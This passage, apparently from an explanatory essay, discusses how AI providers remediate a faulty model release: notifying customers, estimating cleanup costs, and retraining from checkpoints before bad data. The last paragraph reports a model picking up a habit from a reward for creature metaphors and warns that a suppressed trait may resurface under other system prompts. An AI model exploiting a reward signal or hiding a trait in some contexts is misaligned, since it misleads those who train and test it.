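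Customers have to clean up their own copies, so the provider needs to tell them what to look for. The provider knows which accounts called the version and when, but usually not what customers did with the answers. A useful notice would give the version's identifier and exact dates, and ask customers to check published text, shipped code, fine-tuning sets and anything an agent did. If 50,000 businesses spend four hours each on this, that is 200,000 hours of work at the customers' expense. Ordinary users are unlikely to search their old chats. For a serious fault, the provider could place a correction under the original answer and alert the user, but the correction won't reach anyone the user forwarded the answer to.

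If the developer has already trained another model on the bad data, the most reliable remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before that data was introduced and resume training without it. The cost depends on how early the data entered training. In a $100 million training run, repeating the last 5% would cost about $5 million, but if the data was there from the start, the developer would have to pay for the whole run again. The developer also needs to have saved the checkpoint and recorded what data it used afterward.

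Retraining on clean data won't help if the fault came from something other than the data. OpenAI had to remove both the Nerdy personality and the reward for creature metaphors, and a model retrained with that reward could have learned the habit again. Keeping the contaminated model and training it further to suppress the fault costs less. The developer should then test it under several system prompts, because a trait that disappears under one may still appear under another.
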